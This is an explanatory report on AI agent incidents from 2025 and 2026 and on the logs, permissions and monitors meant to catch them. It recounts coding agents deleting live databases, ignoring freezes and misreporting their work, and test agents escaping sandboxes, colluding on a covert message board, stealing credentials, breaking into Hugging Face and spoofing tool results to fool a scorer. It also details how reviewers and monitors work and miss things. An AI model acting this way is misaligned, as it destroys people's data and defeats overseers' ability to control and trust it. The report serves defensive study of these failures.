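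xAI's promise to publish Grok's instructions is the easiest to check, and the company kept it for a time. It opened a GitHub repository called grok-prompts and used it to share its 15 July fixes. But the repository omitted the instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies, even though the company had promised less than two months earlier to let the public review every change. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed the repository's latest update as 2 September.

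At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks public code, listed the last commit as six months old. That implies xAI updated the repository at least once more, around November 2025. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. The xAI repository still existed, so Willison may simply have stopped counting it. But xAI had released Grok 4.20 in February and Grok 4.3 in April. Unless both models ran on the old prompts, the public files no longer matched the instructions in use.

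## Coding agents that deleted live systems

A log of edits to Grok's prompt would at least have identified the account of the person who made them, but when a coding agent changes a live system, the log may identify an employee who never typed the command. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents reportedly used valid permissions to delete live systems. Nobody had stolen a key or weakened a filter, and nothing published about the incidents suggests that anyone intended the damage.

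### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where an AI agent writes apps and the company hosts them. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during this freeze. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

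The agent had access to the live database because it was building the app that used it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so it didn't remove that access. A database log could show when the deletion ran and under which account, but the entry would look like any other authorised deletion. The transcript contained the freeze and another instruction the agent ignored, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

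The agent's own statements were less reliable. Lemkin says the agent made up reports and user data, and told him that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". It gave such explanations after Lemkin, according to Tom's Hardware, asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission, and the question may have shaped its answers. The commands it ran before the deletion, and their results, would be better evidence of the cause.

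Geeks Around Globe lists separate development and live databases among Replit's fixes. An agent that can reach only the development copy can't delete the live data, even if it ignores its instructions.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon disputes the press account of the second incident. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system at AWS, causing a 13-hour outage. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

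Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. Changes normally needed a second person's approval, but this one didn't.

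Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It also told Reuters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

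Amazon has explained how the deletion was possible but not who chose it. Unlike an ordinary script, an agent may decide on a deletion that nobody suggested. The audit log could show the engineer's role, its permissions and the time of the deletion, but only the transcript would show whether the engineer asked for the deletion, approved it or learned of it afterwards. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so the transcript should also show whether it asked this time. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't describe the operation, and without the transcript outsiders can't settle the dispute.

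Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. This protects against mistakes by both engineers and agents, so it makes sense whichever account is right.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

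The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so this one could also delete storage. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` command, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

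The most recent backup elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, records that Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards.

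A full audit log at Railway could show when the deletion happened, which storage volume was deleted and which token was used. Deleting storage with a token for managing domains is unusual enough to trigger an alert, but the alert would have come after the loss. The agent's transcript could show the mismatched credential and the search for a token, which both came before the deletion. A monitor reading the agent's tool calls as they happened would have had a chance to intervene.

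When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. Investigators could test the second claim by searching the transcript for any command that checked the volume. The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but one rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a version control program, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent may therefore have overstated how clearly the written rules covered the case.

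The earliest sign of danger was the token, which had been too powerful since PocketOS created it. A change log would show only that someone had issued a token. To find the problem, PocketOS would have had to check what the token could do. Crane says Railway gave no warning when issuing it.

### Why mistakes matter for sabotage

The published evidence indicates that these deletions were errors. They are still relevant to detecting misaligned agents, because in each case an identity performed an operation it was authorised to perform. An agent that deleted a database to harm its owner would leave the same audit-log entry as one trying to clear an error message. A rule that can't distinguish PocketOS's deletion from routine maintenance would therefore also miss the same deletion done as sabotage.

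Transcripts would probably help less against sabotage. Cursor's agent made no apparent attempt to hide its search for a token, whereas an agent concealing its purpose could describe a deletion as maintenance. Permission limits work in both cases because they don't depend on the agent's motive.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) shows how such limits can affect which log records the evidence. It tested coding agents that had written rules and, in some runs, placed a gate between the agent and a mock service to refuse destructive requests. In one run, the coding agent OpenCode, using a DeepSeek model, tried to purge data through an administrative address. It tried every credential it had found, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. The gate's log recorded the attempts, but the service's own log did not, because the requests never reached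 the service. A company that watched only the service's log would have missed them.

The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In runs with neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60. Such behaviour was uncommon, but a company that runs thousands of agent sessions would see it regularly.

### Separate identities for agents

If an agent uses an engineer's login, the audit log attributes its actions to the engineer. If the agent has its own identity, the log entry names the agent instead. Both example entries below are invented.

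| Field | Agent uses the engineer's login | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | user/j.morris | agent/deploy-helper |
| Acting for | (no such field) | user/j.morris |
| Running in | (no such field) | build-server-4, session 8812 |
| Operation | DeleteEnvironment | DeleteEnvironment |
| Target | billing-live | billing-live |

An investigator can tell from the right-hand entry that an agent acted and which session's transcript to read. The company can also let Morris delete environments but deny the agent that permission, or send an alert whenever any agent deletes something.

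Bhushan (2026), who designs access systems for companies, recommends in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that every authorisation log record the person, the agent and the running program separately, and never merge them into one shared account. Bhushan also argues that authority should narrow each time a person or program delegates work. For example, an agent that hands a job to a second agent should pass on only the permissions that job needs.

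Separate identities wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS. The agent used a token it had found, so Railway would have recorded that token whatever identity the agent had been given. Bhushan proposes keeping long-lived credentials away from the model and having a trusted gateway check each request before attaching a short-lived credential. Even then, the log would show that the agent was acting for Morris, but not whether Morris wanted the deletion.

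An agent with its own identity can also have more power than its task requires. Bhushan cites a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public project. The test environment already gave them the access they used, so they didn't have to break out of it.

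The security company Arkose Labs surveyed 300 business leaders in February 2026, and only 26% were very confident that they could prove an AI agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*).

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a larger survey, published in October 2026, in which the security company Illumio questioned 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Of these, 70% said their organisations let AI take decisions or actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. By these figures, at least 21% of the organisations let AI act this way without being able to audit everything it does.

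Answers depended on how the question was worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% could audit every action. Both figures are respondents' own estimates, and Illumio benefits from the impression of a gap because it sells security products. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers another survey, in which 46% of organisations couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's last 30 days. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and only 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an unauthorised action within minutes.

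### A second model that reviews the command

A check can prevent a deletion only if it runs before the command. Several coding agents now send risky tool calls to a second AI model, which approves or blocks them. The second model uses the conversation (data plane) to decide whether the agent may use a permission (control plane). In effect, it looks for a mismatch between what the user requested and what the agent is about to do, which an audit log can't show.

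OpenAI calls its version auto-review. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can edit only certain files and has no network access. To act outside the sandbox, Codex needs approval from a separate reviewing agent, which considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI describes the feature as a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

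*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

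Auto mode, the Anthropic feature that runs Claude Code's two-stage check, doesn't require a sandbox. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without review, and sends actions such as shell commands and web requests to the reviewing model. Anthropic's default rules block the agent from deleting in bulk, disabling logs or searching stored credentials for a usable token. In one example from the company's incident log, which closely resembles PocketOS, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

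Neither check catches everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which auto-review doesn't monitor. The checks also have to be switched on. Auto-review wasn't running in the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, though OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have flagged the break-in.

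### How often the reviewers are wrong

In OpenAI's tests, auto-review blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or deleting something irreversibly. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures how rarely auto-review blocks commands that users would allow, but not how accurate it is, since users also approve commands they don't understand.

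Anthropic's check missed 17% of real cases but did better against simulated attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

An independent test found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, including cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches of code. Each task had a defined set of things the agent was allowed to change. When agents tried to change something else, the reviewers approved 54% of the attempts in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

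For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the reviewers had no way to know the rule that made the action wrong, because it appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions.

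| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures differ slightly from those of the first run because the reviewers don't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

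Clear limits helped the agents even more. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with a sentence stating the limits, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. Those sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answers, but a busy engineer's instructions may not be. The benchmark also deliberately left its original requests vague, so the high miss rates apply to vague requests, not to all use of these products.

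Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions low for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

A reviewer may also need to know what a command targets. An instruction to cancel a job may identify the job only by number, and the job's owner may appear only in an earlier tool result. In tests that followed a common procedure and stated the limits, reviewers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't see tool results and 4% when they could. PocketOS's `volumeDelete` command likewise identified the volume only by a code. Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer and accepts that the reviewer sometimes can't tell where an identifier came from.

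Commands can also do more than their names suggest. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user asking Claude Code to run a database migration, a change to how the data is organised. The command also dropped three tables, and auto mode allowed it because it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper's alternative runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. Here, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds.

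Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though the testers in its own study approved most of the dangerous commands. The advice is more sensible than that result suggests, because people seem to pay closer attention to less routine decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. A company that required human approval only for a few operations, such as deleting a live database, might get more careful reviews than one that required it for everything.

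## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The agents that deleted live databases used access they already had or could easily find. In July 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls around them and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen early signs in May, and security alarms went off in June and July, but the company didn't shut the tests down for good until after an alarm on 19 July.

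The break-in happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them install software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. The agents used this shared service to exchange messages with each other and reach the internet.

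Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its staff's response, so most of what outsiders know about the company's alarms comes from OpenAI itself.

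### The signals in order

| Date (2026) | Signal | Record | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board; agents reaching the internet | OpenAI hasn't specified | An internal team noticed, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks which network services respond | Network monitoring | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
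| 5 July | An unauthorised user, new repositories, plug-ins and changed settings | Artifactory's configuration | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Signs of an intruder at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security telemetry | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory's roles | Monitoring of calls to OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
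| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials | Files that agents had stored on an outside service | The two companies connected their incidents |

The message board began during training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were also using a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around then. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. If the team was reading transcripts, the first warning came from the data plane, more than six weeks before the break-in.

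On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and within 22 minutes had created two administrator accounts. These were clearly control-plane changes, but OpenAI doesn't report that they set off an alarm. The next day, an alarm went off about the port sweep. Responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI hasn't explained why, but a hacking test produces suspicious traffic even when it goes as planned, which may have made the alarm look less serious.

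The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Responders found the unauthorised user the next day, about nine days after the agents had created the first such accounts. OpenAI's technical report credits the discovery to a monitoring alert in one place and to staff restoring the service in another. The responders took Artifactory offline, removed the agents' shared credential, blocked the weakness that had given the agents administrator rights and reported it to JFrog. Starting a fresh copy of Artifactory also wiped the message board.

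This was a reasonable repair for a compromised server, but it didn't address the agents' behaviour. The configuration showed which accounts and plug-ins they had added, but not what they were trying to achieve. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again by another route. A new message board appeared that afternoon.

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. At 04:38 UTC the next day, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. Working credentials for the company's live systems were on the board 26 minutes later. Over the weekend, the agents gained control of machines in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

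Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts security alerts, and to the correlation of the signals it picked out. According to the company's later timeline, as summarized by the IT company noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security software produced signals, but nobody raised their severity or correlated them during the attack. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

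Elastic says its existing detection rules watch for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. Even if they do, Hugging Face already had signals that nobody had acted on, and more rules could have produced more of them.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, calls related to identities and permissions triggered OpenAI's own alarm. The following day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which made OpenAI realise that the two incidents were the same (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*).

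Alibaba's researchers reportedly learned of a smaller incident in a similar way while training an agent called ROME. Their paper *Let It Flow* (2025) describes firewall alerts about traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, then traced the traffic to the agent by matching the times of the alerts to records of the training runs. At both companies, the alarm that prompted the investigation contained none of the agent's reasoning, and investigators needed the agent's records to explain it.

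### What the agents changed

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster). Agents had also set up load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On 19 July, agents had deleted some of the pods and storage they had created, but an audit log stored elsewhere would still show that these had existed.

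An alarm on every new Artifactory administrator would have taken little effort to run, since a package service should need few administrators. It could have gone off on 26 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff might have responded as they did on 5 July, by repairing the server and restarting the tests, but they would have had nine more days to notice that the agents were working together.

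After the rebuild, the same alarm would probably have come too late. The agents reached the internet, rebuilt their message board and entered Hugging Face without administrator rights over Artifactory. They tried and failed to regain those rights on 9 July, then succeeded on 13 July, two days after the breach. The agents had left other traces before then, including one-year access tokens obtained from Artifactory and control over the virtual machines around their sandboxes. A company would have needed alarms on those events as well.

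The new board was also hard to see in a configuration log, because agents wrote their messages as folder names in Artifactory's store of downloaded packages, where creating folders was routine. But the number of entries was unusual. By 20 July, that part of the store held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of shared files. METR estimated from an initial inspection that less than 5% of the remaining entries came from legitimate use. A monitor that compared the number of entries with normal package downloads might have detected the activity without reading any of the messages.

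At Hugging Face, the agents copied private code and read an internal database. According to noze, the company confirmed that they accessed five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets.

### What the agents wanted

The agents had a strong incentive to cheat because some of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with these tasks searched for other ways to pass, found the board and worked together. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

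Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped to find clues in records of earlier test runs stored on Hugging Face.

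METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR didn't check these classifications closely and warns that the two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

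The difference affects what a company needs to protect. An agent that only wants answers will look for answer files, but one trying to fool a scorer also has reason to interfere with test machines and its own transcript. The agents targeted both. Some tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they were supposed to attack. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the group.

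Hugging Face could see none of this. When the company announced the break-in, it knew that an automated system had taken thousands of actions, but not which model the system used or why it had acted. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits what METR found, but a thief with stolen credentials might also avoid breaking things, and the motive became clear only from the transcripts.

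The transcripts also show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few declined to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email a dataset's owner through a hacked account. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A company therefore can't count on agents to report each other, even when they recognise the problem.

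### Would reading the agents' reasoning have stopped them?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses software to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get round security. In July, OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

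There was plenty for a monitor to find. To give more than a day's warning of the breach, it would have had to page someone before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for two days and had taken over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing provider. They also wrote plainly about what they were doing. One that found the board called it "a covert mailbox among agents", which a fairly simple monitor could have flagged.

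Even so, OpenAI was judging a later system against an incident whose details it already knew, and it had improved its monitor's ability to recognise the behaviours involved during its investigation. Hindsight can make a large difference. In the Oxford test, choosing the alarm threshold after seeing the results roughly doubled one monitor's share of timely alarms.

OpenAI hasn't published a false-positive rate for this counterfactual. The company launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never joined the board. If 20,000 of them had behaved properly and the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of those, responders would have had 200 false alarms. Even a well-behaved agent in a hacking test reasons about how to break into software, so the monitor would have had to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

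No one outside OpenAI appears to have tested the claim. METR's agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and its researchers didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether this was one of them.

A bigger doubt is whether anyone would have stopped the tests after being paged. Evidence from both planes had reached people at OpenAI, and each time the tests went on or restarted. Staff knew about the message board and the internet access in late May. In June, responders traced a network alarm to the right evaluation and let it continue. In July, they found somebody had taken over Artifactory, and testing resumed two days later.

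A page based on the agents' reasoning might still have been more persuasive. Someone could mistake a port sweep during a hacking test for part of the test, or attribute an unauthorised account to a software flaw. An agent's written plan to deceive the scorer with help from agents it was never supposed to contact is harder to explain away. Whether that would have been enough depends on who received the page and what the rules required them to do.

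### False entries in the transcripts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they put a lot of work into falsifying them. METR found spoofed tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. In a spoofed call, the transcript shows a command and a result, but the agent has arranged for a false result to come back or for a different command to run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found no agent that had used the method on a large scale, but couldn't rule out subtler cases.

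OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That seems to contradict METR, whose transcripts contained false results. Both could be right if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log entry after the system had written it. METR found no successful case of that either. Agents did edit log files within their reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI collected by another route. Spoofing changes what the tool returns before the system logs it, so the log accurately records a false result.

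There are other possible explanations. OpenAI's statement appears in a discussion of cheating in both training and evaluation, so it may refer to different runs. OpenAI's monitors may also read a log that METR didn't receive. Or OpenAI may have missed some attempts, since its statement covers only those it observed. METR's first search for deception missed the spoofing too, and its researchers learned of it only on their third visit. OpenAI could resolve the question by identifying the log its monitors read and comparing the 96 transcripts with an independent record of the commands that ran, if it has one.

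An independent record has to come from a place where the agent can't write. A program on the agent's machine reports the result of each command, so an agent that controls the machine can make that program report false results. A network gateway outside the machine can record connections regardless of what the program reports. The company can send those records immediately to append-only storage and keep the storage credentials away from the agents. The gateway's records don't show why an agent made a connection, but they can show that a transcript left one out. According to noze, Hugging Face used network records this way to rule out bulk copying from its internal database.

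On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to interfere with the tool, but an agent with such credentials might be able to blind a sensor or feed it false data. A company therefore can't assume that its security software is safe from an agent just because the software runs separately.

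Comparing the board with the agents' transcripts also helps, though both records are imperfect. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and found the exact tool call behind 93 of them. Two others were missing from the transcript of an agent whose machine had reset, wiping part of that transcript. The agent later reasoned about messages it didn't remember sending. The board may also be incomplete, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. METR found no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out.

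The agents also had trouble with unreliable records, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

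Hugging Face faced a similar problem when it reconstructed the attack. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which the link blog skybrian-links extracted from the company's account, states that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox. Those logs were very useful, but they came from a machine that the intruder had controlled. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

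METR found no sign that the agents had falsified their chain of thought to fool the scorer. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. Their reasoning may therefore be more trustworthy than the tool results in the same transcripts. Agents that expect a monitor to read their reasoning may behave differently.

### Reading millions of words of evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR's researchers couldn't read them all. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits provided by OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covered their other analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its account was misleading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that a code change labelled as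 diagnostics was a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company.

OpenAI could let outsiders read these transcripts with less intrusion on privacy than usual, because they came from tests rather than customers' conversations. But the agents had taken credentials and data from Hugging Face, and some of that material was probably in the transcripts. OpenAI protected its own secrets by limiting METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removing some figures.

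### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is introducing the same basic control-plane monitoring across its research systems, covering identities, permissions, networks and configuration. New controls are meant to stop a test, or a service that agents have taken over, from changing its own network limits. The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and building a tool to halt every run of a chosen evaluation at once.

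In the data plane, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations where the model can use tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the rule covers every research workload with tools. This closes the most obvious gap, since OpenAI's existing monitors weren't running on ExploitGym.

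OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts from its monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. They no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. Had this rule been in place in June, it might have changed the outcome.

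On 19 July, the alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. If someone had been paged at 12:03 and followed the new rule, the runs would have paused by 12:33, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and created another administrator account at 16:48. At Hugging Face, stolen credentials took only 26 minutes to reach the message board. A monitor that first noticed the attack at that point and took half an hour to notify anyone would have been too late to keep the credentials from spreading. OpenAI is working on systems that stop a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

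Monitoring an agent's reasoning may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The agents in July announced their plans in writing. If a model didn't, OpenAI would have to rely more on monitoring its actions, such as creating accounts and making connections.

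## Anthropic's search of its own evaluation transcripts

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and, the next day, identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It contacted the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.

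The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic could find them months later because it generally keeps transcripts of its tests.

### What each search counted

| Search | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests | Three incidents, in six runs |
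| August | A batch of transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Published 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

A run is one test session, in which a model works on a task while the system logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). The first figure counts runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, so it doesn't show how often Claude went online. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company, so the six runs count as three incidents. About one run in 23,500 involved a break-in.

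The fourth incident happened in January but was discovered in August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had relied on AI agents because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. An accurate record of each test's network settings might have prevented this, because Anthropic could have used it to decide which transcripts to read.

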